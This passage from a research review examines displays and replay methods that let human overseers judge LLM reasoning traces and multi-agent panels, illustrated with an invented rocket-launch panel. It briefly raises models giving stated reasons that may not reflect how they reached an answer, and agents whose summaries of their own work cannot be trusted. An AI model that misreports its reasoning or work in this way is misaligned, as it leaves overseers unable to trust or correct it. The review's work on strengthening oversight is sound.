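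*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) describes the wider risk that comparing models with people affects researchers' questions and methods as well as their vocabulary. The paper also gives step-by-step reasoning in language models as an example of where the comparison has been productive.

The display tool ReTrace shows how much the labels depend on the instructions given to the labelling model. In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) also used Gemini-2.5-Pro to label traces from DeepSeek-R1, but they asked it for the phases of one agent's work. ReTrace first splits the trace at every line break and numbers the pieces. Gemini then groups consecutive pieces into up to four phases, divides these into subphases such as "Correction" and "Try Alternative", and summarises each one. It refers to the pieces by number and the program restores the original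 wording, so a user who opens a subphase reads what DeepSeek-R1 wrote.

The table shows an invented trace in which a reasoning model decides on the launch in five sentences. The voices are also invented and follow the criteria that Kim and colleagues gave their judge. The last column uses ReTrace's phases.

| Sentence | Possible voice | Phase in ReTrace |
|---|---|---|
| I need to decide whether to approve the launch. | Planner | Problem definition |
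| The rocket passed every test, so approve. | Planner | Initial solution |
| Wait, no test covered the backup valve below freezing. | Sceptic | Refinement and verification |
| But a valve of the same type worked in the cold last year. | Engineer | Refinement and verification |
| So the answer is to approve. | Planner | Final decision |

The director sees the same words as an engineer answering a sceptic when the voices are displayed, and as one author raising and settling a doubt when the phases are displayed. Neither column shows whether the doubt affected the answer.

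Felder and colleagues considered drawing traces as storylines, in which each character has a line running through time, but decided against it because they regard a trace as the work of a single agent. They built two other layouts. One fills the screen with blocks, one per phase, that open to show the subphases and then the text. The other is a timeline on which the length of each phase is proportional to its number of steps.

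The choice of layout affects what stands out. DeepSeek-R1 spent 65.3% of its steps on checking and refinement when it had to add 48 hair clips to half that number, and 88.3% on a question about the dates of a medieval war. The timeline makes this obvious, but the blocks start out the same size, which Felder and colleagues warn may distort how important each phase looks. In the timeline, however, a short phase can shrink until it is easy to overlook, as the sentence about the valve would in a real trace of several thousand words.

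Phases are the safer default for an overseer because a wrong speaker label can add a participant who was never there, while a wrong phase label misdescribes a step. Both displays show only what the model wrote, and Felder and colleagues do not claim that a trace accurately reflects the computation behind it. The model may write some of its reasons after it has in effect settled on an answer, as the debating agents often did in *Who Convinced Whom?*.

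### Turning conversational surprise up and down

Kim and colleagues also intervened in a model's activations, because counting behaviours can't show whether they help the model reason. They used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature that becomes active on words such as "Oh!", and labelled it as a marker of surprise, realisation or acknowledgment. Of the sampled texts that activated it, 65.7% had a conversational setting. They added the feature's direction to the activation at layer 15 for every token the model wrote, using a positive strength to strengthen the feature or a negative one to weaken it.

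The model had to solve 1,024 puzzles from the Countdown game, in which players use basic arithmetic to make a target number from a given set of numbers. For example, they can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

| Strength | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| −10 | 23.8% |
| 0 | 27.1% |
| +10 | 54.8% |

Upward steering also increased all four conversational behaviours and added an average of 5.8 explicit checks of the result per trace. The choice of feature mattered a great deal. Steering randomly chosen conversational features produced accuracy only about 4 percentage points higher than steering random features of other kinds.

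This is good evidence that a change towards a more conversational style can improve the model's answers on this puzzle, but weaker evidence that a debate produces the improvement. In one example, the model had to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without steering, it wrote a short trace and used numbers it hadn't been given. With upward steering, it repeatedly wrote "Wait", tried one combination after another, and eventually found (46 + 54) + (52 − 77). The trace reads like one person who keeps trying. Kim and colleagues estimate that about 22% of the effect on accuracy came through checking and similar strategies, but their statistical analysis leaves the rest unexplained.

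The small loss from downward steering is another reason for caution. If debate were responsible for most of the model's normal success, suppressing it should have lowered performance by more than 3.3 percentage points, although the unsteered model may have had little debate to suppress.

Kim and colleagues also cite feature counts as evidence of diverse perspectives inside the model. After correcting for length, they found that upward steering activated about 316 more personality-related features and 391 more expertise-related features than no steering. These labels are doubtful. A language model sorted the features by their short descriptions and classed nearly half of all 32,768 as expertise-related. Feature 26139 appears in both of the researchers' lists, once as "phrases related to social interaction and community engagement" and once as "mathematical concepts related to integers and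 their properties". Another supposed personality feature concerns gambling and casinos. A model doing arithmetic could therefore activate more of these features without adopting a new persona.

The experiment used DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a distilled model, meaning a small model trained on the outputs of a larger one, rather than the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the steering on a larger model or of the voice counts with different instructions. The machine-learning conference ICML lists the paper by Kim and colleagues in its 2026 programme.

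Even a perfect replication would not show the launch director whether the sceptic mattered, because the researchers added the direction at every token, whichever voice was supposedly speaking, and so changed the style of the whole trace. A replay with and without the sentence about the valve would test whether that sentence mattered, regardless of whether the director attributes it to a sceptic or to a second thought.

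### Training a model to write a dialogue

Kim and colleagues also looked at where the conversational style comes from. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small base model, on Countdown by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs so that the model produces more like them. They rewarded only correct answers and the right format. Over 250 steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and self-questioning and conflict became more frequent. Reconciliation hardly increased, so the model seldom combined the competing approaches.

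In a second experiment, the model was first trained on 500 worked examples, written either as conversations between personas or as monologues about the same problems. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the version trained on conversations reached about 38% and the version trained on monologues 28%, though the gap later closed. On Llama-3.2-3B, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%.

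The two sets of examples may differ in more than the number of speakers. In one conversation about common divisors, a speaker wrongly rejects the pair 2 and 7, and the other speaker points out the mistake. The matching monologue goes straight to the solution. The conversations may therefore have taught the models to catch errors, which a person working alone also does. A third set of examples, with the same mistakes and corrections in a single voice, would separate the effect of correcting errors from the effect of having several speakers.

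Shu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DialogueReason*, trained models to write their reasoning as an open dialogue between agents. They started from the view that QwQ-32B is a monologue reasoner and that its repeated "Wait..." is a sign of wandering attention, whereas Kim and colleagues count similar words from the same model as signs of a debate.

Shu and colleagues joined several unrelated questions into one prompt to expose the weaknesses of monologues. The table shows the share of questions that QwQ-32B answered correctly. MATH-500 and AIME24 are sets of competition mathematics problems, and AIME24 is harder.

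| Questions in the prompt | MATH-500 | AIME24 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.6% | 74.4% | 65.9% |
| 5 | 93.9% | 47.7% | 55.4% |
| 10 | 89.6% | 26.7% | 45.7% |

In some traces, the model jumped between questions without finishing any. In others, it answered only the first or tried to reuse the first question's method on the rest. Shu and colleagues attribute this to the monologue style, but the model's reasoning on ten AIME24 questions was also only about 3% longer than on one, so each question got roughly a tenth of the usual reasoning.

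Shu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train QwQ-32B and a Qwen base model to reason in dialogue. The design specifies the agents, the setting they share and how they interact. They report that the dialogue model beat the monologue model on the more complex combined questions, and argue that its reasoning is easier to interpret.

An explicit dialogue solves the labelling problem because the speakers' names are in the text. A display can colour the turns without a judge, and anyone who replays the trace can see which lines to remove. But one model writes every part, as in Solo Performance Prompting, so a turn under the sceptic's name shows only that the model wrote an objection in that role.

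## User studies: what people understand with these displays

An accurate display helps an overseer only if the overseer reads it correctly. Researchers have tested this for AgentLens, AGDebugger, DiLLS and ReTrace, and for the sunburst that shows a chatbot's character. They have also tested two tools for following a single agent's work. VibeTrace, from *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026), draws a coding agent's run as a tree of steps. The dashboard in *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) shows each agent at a desk in a cartoon office and lists its actions as a feed of labelled events.

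| Study | Display | Participants | What they examined | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | AgentLens | 14, mostly students | Many agents in a simulated town | Replay on a map, with text records |
| Epperson and colleagues | AGDebugger | 6 looking for errors, 8 others correcting them | A team of five agents | The same tool without resets or overview chart (first group only) |
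| Sheng and colleagues | DiLLS | 12 developers | A team of five agents | A log of operations |
| Yan and colleagues | VibeTrace | 20 users of coding agents | One coding agent | The log in the terminal |
| Zhao and colleagues | AgentGUI | 8 | One agent | Another dashboard |
| Felder and colleagues | ReTrace | 18 from a university | One model's reasoning | Raw text |
| Karny and colleagues | Sunburst and drift panel | 246 recruited online | One chatbot | A list of trait definitions |

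Only the studies of AgentLens, AGDebugger and DiLLS involved several agents. The residents of the simulated town in the AgentLens study had characters and relationships, but no common decision to make. The AGDebugger and DiLLS studies each used a five-agent team, with an orchestrator and specialists who divided up a research question. None of the studies used a panel like the one in the launch example, whose members argue for different answers before a decision.

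### Finding facts in a log

The clearest gains are in speed. Yan and colleagues wrote one multiple-choice question about each of ten excerpts from real coding sessions, asking what the agent had done, where an error lay or what had caused it. Each participant answered five questions with VibeTrace and five with the terminal log. They took an average of 44.0 seconds per question and got 95% right with VibeTrace, compared with 99.7 seconds and 76% with the log.

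In the AgentGUI study, each participant examined two runs, one in AgentGUI and one in the dashboard that comes with the agent. In one run the agent trained an image classifier, and in the other it improved a prompt for answering medical questions. Participants answered 14 or 15 questions about each run, such as how the agent had spent its time or what files it had produced. They took 90 seconds per question and answered 93% correctly with AgentGUI, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the agent's dashboard. One participant's score of 50% with the agent's dashboard accounts for part of the difference in accuracy, since the other seven averaged about 84% with it. Even so, this comparison is more demanding than most, because the alternative was another display rather than a plain log.

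AgentLens saved participants more time on some questions about several agents. They answered a simple question about one agent in 33% less time than with the replay, and a question about interactions between agents in 78% less. They also had to reconstruct how a topic, such as the Valentine's Day party, had spread through the town. Nine of the 14 managed this with AgentLens, and nearly all of them considered it impossible with the replay and text records.

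Participants can also be accurate because the display shows them the answer. In the ReTrace study, participants estimated how much of a model's reasoning went into checking its work. The median error was 14.6 percentage points with raw text and 0.3 with either of the two displays. Both displays show the percentage, so the result establishes little more than that participants could find it.

Other questions in the same study required more interpretation. Two researchers graded participants' summaries of the model's strategy from 0 to 2, without knowing which format each person had used. The median grade was 1.5 with either display and 1.0 with raw text. When participants were asked for the step at which the model became confident of its answer, 13 of the 18 were right with the nested blocks, 11 with raw text and 8 with the timeline. Four people using the displays chose a much earlier step,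 in the phase where the model first reached a solution. One of them argued that the model had already solved the problem by then, which is a reasonable reading of the question.

A launch director asking when the panel settled on approval would face the same ambiguity, because "settled" could mean when a majority of the agents approved or when the last objection disappeared. Designers should test a timeline on that question before assuming it helps.

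### Locating a fault

Sheng and colleagues gave each developer 20 minutes to examine each of two failed runs, one with DiLLS and the other with a version that showed only the log of operations. Developers reported an average of 3.67 failures with DiLLS and 2.25 with the log. The advantage was greatest for failures that only become visible across many messages, such as an impractical plan or an action the agents skipped.

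These figures count the failures people reported, and some of the diagnoses may have been wrong. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no ground truth, so they asked participants to support each diagnosis with evidence from the run. Three people examined each run in each condition, which allowed the researchers to measure agreement as well. All three reported 58% of the failures found with DiLLS and 20% of those found with the log. The higher agreement may mean DiLLS led people to real problems, but agreement would also rise if everyone followed the same warning signs on the screen, even misleading ones.

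One participant questioned what DiLLS displayed. The agents had changed their plan and assessed the result as progress, but she noticed that they had again found an article's web address without extracting the information they needed from the article. When she opened the details, it seemed to her that the agents had assessed their progress without considering everything they had learned under the earlier plans. The display helped her because she compared the agents' assessment with what they had done.

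Epperson and colleagues found that people described errors in failed runs equally well with and without AGDebugger's resets and overview chart. Six researchers and graduate students at Microsoft each looked for errors in two runs, one with the full tool and one without those features. Five of the six preferred the full tool. Participants typically spent about ten of their 15 minutes reading before they edited a message, which left little time for the extra features to help.

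Eight other participants then received a list of the errors and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer. Two succeeded. Both had edited messages near the start of the conversation, though two people are too few to show that early edits work better. The group of eight made 24 edits, 14 of which made an instruction more specific.

Participants were often unsure whether an edit had worked, because the agents' replies could vary between runs even without an edit, and a change sometimes took several turns to have a visible effect. A launch director who replayed the discussion only once would also be unsure.

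An error that a display highlights may also have had no effect on the outcome. In a separate study of VibeTrace, eight experienced users tried it on set tasks and on their own work. One had asked an agent to compare two interface techniques and present the results as a web page, but the agent never produced the page. VibeTrace marked three errors in red. The first was a search that hit a usage limit, but later searches worked normally. The other two occurred because the agent lacked the tool for writing files, which the user learned from the agent's own summary at the last step. The tree had led him to a plausible explanation, but to confirm it he would have had to give the agent the missing tool and rerun the task.

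### Predicting and judging a model's behaviour

The two studies of neural transparency tested displays of a model's activations on non-developers. In the 2025 study, Karny and colleagues had participants design a chatbot for emotional support. Participants misjudged how strongly their instructions would activate 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse.

The larger study, from 2026, tested whether a display reduces such errors. Participants read a chatbot's instructions and rated it on six traits, from −10 to +10, then chatted with it for ten minutes and rated it again. Everyone did this once without a display. In a second session, with a different chatbot, Karny and colleagues randomly assigned 81 people to no display, 85 to a static sunburst calculated from the instructions, and 80 to a sunburst and drift panel that updated at every turn.

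The researchers rescaled the ratings to run from −1 to 1 and compared them with the scores calculated from the model's activations:

error = √[ (1/6) · Σ (rating − score)² ], summed over the six traits

An error of 0.6 therefore means being about six points off on the original scale. Without a display, people were off by about that much, and chatting did not reduce the error. Measured against the scores for the instructions alone, the average error rose from 0.57 before the chat to 0.63 after it for a helpful assistant, and from 0.63 to 0.71 for a role-playing character.

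The table shows how the two displays together compared with no display in the second session. The effect size is the difference between the groups' average errors, divided by the standard deviation. Negative values mean that people with a display made smaller errors.

| When participants rated the chatbot | Score used for comparison | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Before chatting | From the instructions alone | −0.49 |
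| After chatting | From the instructions alone | −0.34 |
| After chatting | At the last turn | −0.35 |
| After chatting | Average over the conversation | −0.36 |

These effects are modest. If errors follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.36 means that a random person with a display would be more accurate than a random person without one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if displays had no effect. The updating display did better than the static one on the average over the conversation (effect size −0.32), but not significantly better on the other two ratings made after the chat. The displays mainly helped people who talked to the role-playing character, whose behaviour was harder to predict.

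The main difficulty is that the display shows the same scores the researchers used to mark participants' ratings, so participants who trusted the chart would do well even if it misdescribed the chatbot. Karny and colleagues reply that people couldn't simply copy a value, because they had to judge the whole conversation and the values changed from turn to turn. That is good evidence that participants learned to combine readings from the display, but it doesn't show that the readings described the chatbot's behaviour better than the participants' own impressions did.

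One participant, who had asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends, ignored the display, called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The model's empathy score was negative at every turn and averaged −0.38. Karny and colleagues count the rating as the largest possible error on that trait, although they note that the replies read as supportive. The participant may have described the replies correctly while the score measured something that didn't show in them. Independent readers could have provided a second standard by rating the replies without seeing the scores.

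ELIA explains circuit graphs to non-specialists. A reader can fully understand an explanation and still be misled if the graph misrepresents the model, so Eidt and Feldhus tested the graphs as well as the explanations. A display of the safety reviewer's caution would need a similar check before anyone tested how well overseers read it.

### Confidence, trust and accuracy

In the 2026 neural transparency study, participants without a display became more confident but not more accurate. They rated their ability to predict the chatbot 0.41 points higher at the end than at the start on a seven-point scale, and their trust rose by 0.27 points. Participants with a display showed no such rise in confidence, which Karny and colleagues interpret as a sign that the display tempers overconfidence. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on accuracy, because it comes from the change within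 one group and the result for self-rated predictive ability only just reached significance (p = 0.046).

Other displays did raise confidence. Developers using DiLLS rated their confidence in their findings at 4.50 out of 5, against 3.42 with the log. There was no ground truth, so we cannot tell whether the extra confidence was justified. In the 2025 neural transparency study, people who saw the sunburst trusted their chatbot more but did not change how they revised its instructions.

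Research on written explanations gives more reason for concern. Karny and colleagues cite studies in which explanations increased people's trust, but the size of the increase depended less on whether the explanations were correct than on how they were presented and framed. Even explanations that misrepresented how the system had reached its answer increased trust. When people could read a model's reasoning, their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with its answer, and less on the quality of the reasoning.

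In the launch case, a clear diagram linking the engineer's cold test to the reviewer's concession could therefore reassure the director even if the link were wrong. A director who already favours launching would be especially likely to accept it.

Felder and colleagues argue that displays can reduce over-reliance on a model by exposing its flaws. People who see it repeat checks and abandon attempts may stop treating it as infallible and rely on it only where that is justified. Some participants reported more doubt after seeing how often the model hesitated, but most of the others said that understanding its reasoning made them more confident.

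The ReTrace study couldn't show which effect is stronger. Participants judged whether the model's answer was correct, and 17 of 18 were right with raw text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The questions were easy enough for people to check the answers themselves, so a display could hardly improve their judgment. A better test would use harder questions that the model sometimes gets wrong. If a display helps people trust the model appropriately, their confidence should fall more on the wrong answers than on the right ones.

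Other designers try to limit over-reliance through what they display. Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, who doubted agents' summaries of their own work and preferred records of observable actions, so VibeTrace builds its tree from recorded actions. DiLLS organises the record and points to likely problems, but Sheng and colleagues leave the developer to interpret the failure. Both approaches are sensible, but neither study measured whether people relied less on the tool when it was wrong.

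### Whether people can identify influence

None of the seven studies in the table planted a known influence in a run and asked people to find it. They mostly asked people what happened, what went wrong or how a model behaves. A launch director could answer all of these questions about the panel and still not know whether the engineer had changed the decision.

The AgentLens study gave participants tasks about the causes of an agent's behaviour. On the harder task, more than 42% failed with the replay and text records, and AgentLens cut the average time by 72%. Participants also rated its cause-tracing feature 4.0 out of 5 for being credible and matching their expectations. The rating shows that the links seemed plausible, but that is weak evidence that they are correct, since some are based on similar wording.

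One participant made a more convincing discovery in another task. While looking for unexpected behaviour, the participant noticed that one agent could see what another was doing in the next room, and that this affected its later decisions. The participant suggested correcting the simulation, because people can't see through walls. The display revealed an unexpected way for one agent to influence another, although the study did not block it to measure its effect.

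A direct test would need discussions in which researchers had already measured the messages' influence by replay. In one version of the launch discussion, the engineer's message about the cold test might raise the approval rate from 0.5 to 0.8. In another, the message would be just as prominent, but the approval rate would be 0.8 with or without it. Participants would see either the plain transcript or the display and say whether the message had influenced the decision. The test needs both versions of the discussion because, with only the first, a display that made everyone credit the engineer would get a perfect score.

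Such a test would need more people than most of these studies had. Suppose participants with the transcript are right half the time, which is no better than guessing, and those with the display are right 70% of the time. If each person judges one discussion, the researchers would need about 90 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could recruit fewer if each person judged several discussions, but participants might then learn what kind of message the researchers had planted.

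The choice of participants also matters. The DiLLS and VibeTrace studies recruited people who already worked with agents and whose average age was about 24. The director who signs off a launch may know a great deal about rockets and very little about language models. That knowledge could help the director notice that a valve "of the same type" proves little, or lead them to credit whichever agent made the best engineering argument.

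## Joining the evidence in one tool for the overseer

A single screen could show the launch director the transcript, replay results, and measurements from inside the model. Most of the parts exist separately, but nobody appears to have published a tool that combines them for a panel of personas, so the design described here is a proposal.

The interface built by Karny and colleagues comes closest to joining a conversation with a view of the model. It shows a chat beside scores from the model's activations, but covers only one chatbot at a time. The report from Shah's tool comes closest to showing influence, but covers only single agents. One side lists an agent's steps, each with the mix of good and bad outcomes that followed when the tool resampled it. The other side gives each step's effect with a 95% interval, and the text the agent had read before the critical decision. AGDebugger lets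 users edit and re-run a conversation among several agents, but leaves them to judge whether an edit caused a change in the outcome. Zhao and colleagues observe that tools for watching agents often leave out steering, while tools for steering often work with only one agent framework.

### What the program has to record

To replay a turn, the program needs everything the agent had in front of it. For each run, it should store:

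- the persona text of every agent, including any description of the other agents
- the exact prompt at every turn, with the tag on each message and any cuts the program made
- the model's name and version, and sampling settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is
- every reply and every tool result
- each agent's position after every turn
- the speaking order and the decision rule, including the summarising agent's instructions

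*MIVAIS* (Stähle, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that records much of this when people and software agents analyse data together. The platform logs what each participant observed, did and wrote to the others, and is designed to capture enough detail to reconstruct a whole session. But its session replay only plays back the recording, so it can't measure influence.

Recording positions takes extra calls, because most agents are silent at any given turn. After each message, the program could give each agent a separate copy of the conversation, ask it to choose between "approve" and "postpone", and then discard the copy so that the question never enters the debate. The launch debate has three agents and seven messages, so this would take 21 short calls. The answers would fill the cells marked as silent in the position table.

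The program also has to show that it can restore a run. In *ReplayRCA*, a study of agents in the simulated back office of an online shop, Canale and Soulis (2026) repeat every recorded action and check that each result matches the record byte for byte before they change anything. On a panel, the model is the weak point, because the provider may have updated it since the original run. Shah's tool therefore reports how often the model repeats its original action when nothing has changed. The director should see that figure too, since replays on an updated model show the new model's behaviour.

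The EU AI Act requires less than this list. High-risk systems must automatically log events throughout their lifetime, and companies that provide or use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The design must also let overseers understand the system's limits, interpret its output, guard against over-reliance, and override or stop it. The Act doesn't require anyone to measure which agent influenced a decision. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruitment and credit scoring, but not a company's decision to launch a satellite. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had come into force and postponed these duties. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

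### From a timeline to measured arrows

The tool would start with a timeline and flag every turn at which an agent changed sides. In the launch discussion, it would flag only message 7, where the safety reviewer switched. The first candidates for replay would be messages 4 to 6, which the reviewer had read since its previous message.

*Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes two graphs that are easy to confuse in a display. The exposure graph has an arrow from one agent to another if the second has received the first one's messages. The influence graph has an arrow only if those messages had an effect. An agent can directly influence only agents that received its messages, so every arrow in the influence graph also appears in the exposure graph. The tool could draw exposure as thin grey lines and add a solid arrow once a replay has measured an effect.

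A third kind of link is a dependency that a language model infers from the log, as in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Even when given the correct answer, the method identified the right step in only 22% to 28% of the long, hand-crafted logs in Who&When. The program can use these links to prioritise what to replay, but they should be drawn differently from measured ones, for example as dotted lines.

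Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, already keep the two apart, though their graph links kinds of error rather than agents. They look for errors that tend to follow one another across many logs, repair the earlier error, and let the agent continue:

strength of link = share of successfully repaired runs in which the later error disappears

They use both inferred and tested links to detect errors, but rely on the tested ones to explain them. An overseer's tool could do the same, with two changes. It would distinguish the two kinds of link, because their detector puts both on one scale from 0 to 1, so a strength of 0.3 could be a correlation or a measured effect. It would also add a control, missing from their formula, for errors that would have disappeared on any second attempt.

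Canale and Soulis avoid the second problem with a placebo. They replay the agent's original action from the same point and subtract its success rate from that of the corrected action. They run five continuations of each, enough for an average over 62 failures but too few for a single arrow. If the two rates were 0.8 and 0.2, the interval around the difference would extend about 0.5 either way.

Replaying only the flagged turns would miss the budget officer, who never changed sides and may have swayed the summarising agent directly. The tool therefore also has to remove each agent, one at a time. Having a model predict what would happen without an agent takes less compute, but in *Agents that Matter* these predictions differed from the results of actual removal in 30% to 52% of cases on PlanCraft. In most of these errors, the model predicted success where the system failed, and more capable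 models were not consistently more accurate.

Each arrow needs a size, an interval and a caption naming the outcome and what the program removed or replaced. The caption should name the outcome because an agent can improve one measure and worsen another. In a medical system that *Agents that Matter* examined, some agents improved diagnostic accuracy but lowered ethics scores.

A tool that tests many links will draw some false arrows by chance, about one for every 20 links with no effect if it uses 95% intervals. Picking the largest effects from a batch of runs also tends to exaggerate their size. *Who Convinced Whom?* addressed this by screening candidates on half of the questions and confirming them on the other half. The tool could similarly use one batch of replays to choose the arrows and a new batch to measure them.

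### The launch on one screen

The table shows what the director might see beneath the timeline. All the numbers are invented, and each condition has 50 runs. The rates with an agent removed are the same ones used earlier for leave-one-out scores.

| What the program changed | Outcome | Rate as it was → rate after the change | Influence (95% interval) | Display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted message 4 (budget officer: contract) | Reviewer approves in message 7 | 0.80 → 0.78 | 0.02 (−0.14 to 0.18) | No arrow |
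| Deleted message 5 (engineer: cold test) | Reviewer approves in message 7 | 0.80 → 0.20 | 0.60 (0.44 to 0.76) | Arrow |
| Deleted message 6 (budget officer: Friday) | Reviewer approves in message 7 | 0.80 → 0.72 | 0.08 (−0.09 to 0.25) | No arrow |
| Replaced message 7 with a repeated objection | Panel approves | 0.90 → 0.40 | 0.50 (0.34 to 0.66) | Arrow |
| Removed the budget officer | Panel approves | 0.80 → 0.20 | 0.60 (0.44 to 0.76) | Arrow |
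| Removed the engineer | Panel approves | 0.80 → 0.50 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.48) | Arrow |
| Removed the safety reviewer | Panel approves | 0.80 → 0.90 | −0.10 (−0.24 to 0.04) | No arrow |

The fourth row starts from 0.90 because it covers only runs in which the reviewer concedes. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* describes a method, C3, that the program could use to get the replacement for message 7. C3 keeps the earlier history fixed, samples alternative messages from one agent and compares what follows.

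The table would take 2,250 model calls, not counting a second batch to confirm the arrows. Zhang's MyAG can resume a run from a stored state and records the tokens and time each run uses, so a tool built on it could estimate the tokens and time a replay would need before the director orders it. The director should also be able to open the runs behind an arrow and see how they differ. *InconLens* (2026) was designed to compare repeated runs of the same task, whereas most debugging tools examine one run at a time.

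If the model has open weights, the tool can add a line on what happened inside it. For example, the line might show that in 31 of the 40 runs in which the reviewer conceded, the model's internal state already favoured "approve" before it began writing message 7. This line should stay separate from the arrows because it describes when an answer formed inside the model, not how much a message changed the decision. Neuronpedia, an open-source platform for exploring the insides of models, already offers the Assistant Axis, the Jacobian lens and a circuit tracer, but someone would still have to connect them to the panel's log.

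### When the sources disagree

In message 7, the reviewer credits the engineer's cold test, but in the replays the budget officer had twice the engineer's influence on the approval. Averaging the two sources into one score would hide two separate findings, that the engineer changed the reviewer's position and that the approval depended more on the budget officer. The top of the screen should state both, each with a link to its evidence.

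The intervals for the budget officer and the engineer overlap slightly, so a reader might conclude that the data can't separate them. A direct comparison is more precise because the full panel's approval rate is part of both scores and cancels out:

(0.8 − 0.2) − (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3

The interval for this difference runs from 0.12 to 0.48, so the budget officer's larger influence is unlikely to be due to chance.

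The sources would contradict each other if the reviewer cited the cold test as its reason for conceding but conceded just as often in replays without message 5. The tool should then show the stated reason beside the measured effect and its interval. An effect of 0 with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05 is strong evidence against the stated reason, whereas an interval from −0.3 to 0.3 means the program needs more runs. The tool should also check that no other agent brought up the cold test in the replays.

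Najarro and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of evidence, but agreement between sources is weak support if they rely on the same information. If the reviewer's stated reason, a dotted link and a judge model's verdict all rely on the same sentence in message 7, the tool should group them as one piece of evidence.

### What access each step needs

| Step | Access needed | Already built | Still a proposal |
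|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline, flagged turns, dotted links | Log only | Timelines in AgentLens; inferred links from Hou and colleagues | Using the links only to choose replays |
| Private positions after each turn | Ability to call the agents during the run | Positions after every round in *Who Convinced Whom?* | Asking silent agents after every message |
| Replays and solid arrows | Ability to re-run the system with edited messages | Effects with intervals for single agents by Shah; edited re-runs of agent teams in AGDebugger | Arrows with intervals between persona agents |
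| Internal evidence | Open weights | Chat beside activation scores by Karny and colleagues | Measurements attached to the turns of a panel |

An overseer with only a log can therefore see what to test but can't draw any solid arrows. Most companies that build a panel on a commercial model could complete every step except the last.

### Testing the tool with a planted influence

Researchers can test the tool on panels where they have set each agent's influence themselves. Shah did this for artificial models of an agent's run, and the same could work for a panel. Suppose a simple program replaces the summarising agent. It approves with a probability of 0.8 if the engineer's final position is "approve" and 0.3 if it is "postpone", and ignores everyone else. If the engineer follows a script and never changes sides, its final position has an influence of exactly 0.5 and the other agents have none,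 however much they write.

The researchers would then measure, over many panels, how often the tool draws the engineer's arrow, how often its 95% interval contains 0.5, and how often it draws an arrow from anyone else. The tool may run the decision rule during this test, but the log it reads must not contain the rule, because the tool could then look up the answer.

Varying the size of the planted influence would show how small an effect the tool can detect. With 50 runs per condition and approval rates centred on 0.5, it should detect an influence of 0.3 in about 88% of panels, 0.2 in 53% and 0.1 in 17%. A missing arrow is therefore weak evidence that an agent had no influence.

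The position of the planted influence should vary too. Canale and Soulis cite work in which a program that always names the last step as the cause is right 67% to 96% of the time on existing test sets, but does little better than chance on failures whose cause a replay has confirmed. Some panels should contain no planted influence, so that a tool that always names somebody loses points.

A fixed decision rule tests the replays and the statistics, but not whether the tool can follow persuasion between agents. To test that, researchers could give one agent a decisive fact, such as the cold test, and let the panel talk freely. They would first have to measure the fact's influence with far more runs than the tool gets, because the agents might ignore it. They should also discard panels whose results are too unstable to serve as a reference. Canale and Soulis did something similar and kept 103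 of 143 candidate runs.

The director needs the tool before signing, so researchers should also test it on unfinished decisions. In the experiments by Canale and Soulis, GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best of 13 models at repairing failed runs after the fact, but the weakest of five at stepping in during a run. On the same runs, it scored 14.5 points lower at stepping in than at repairing them afterwards.
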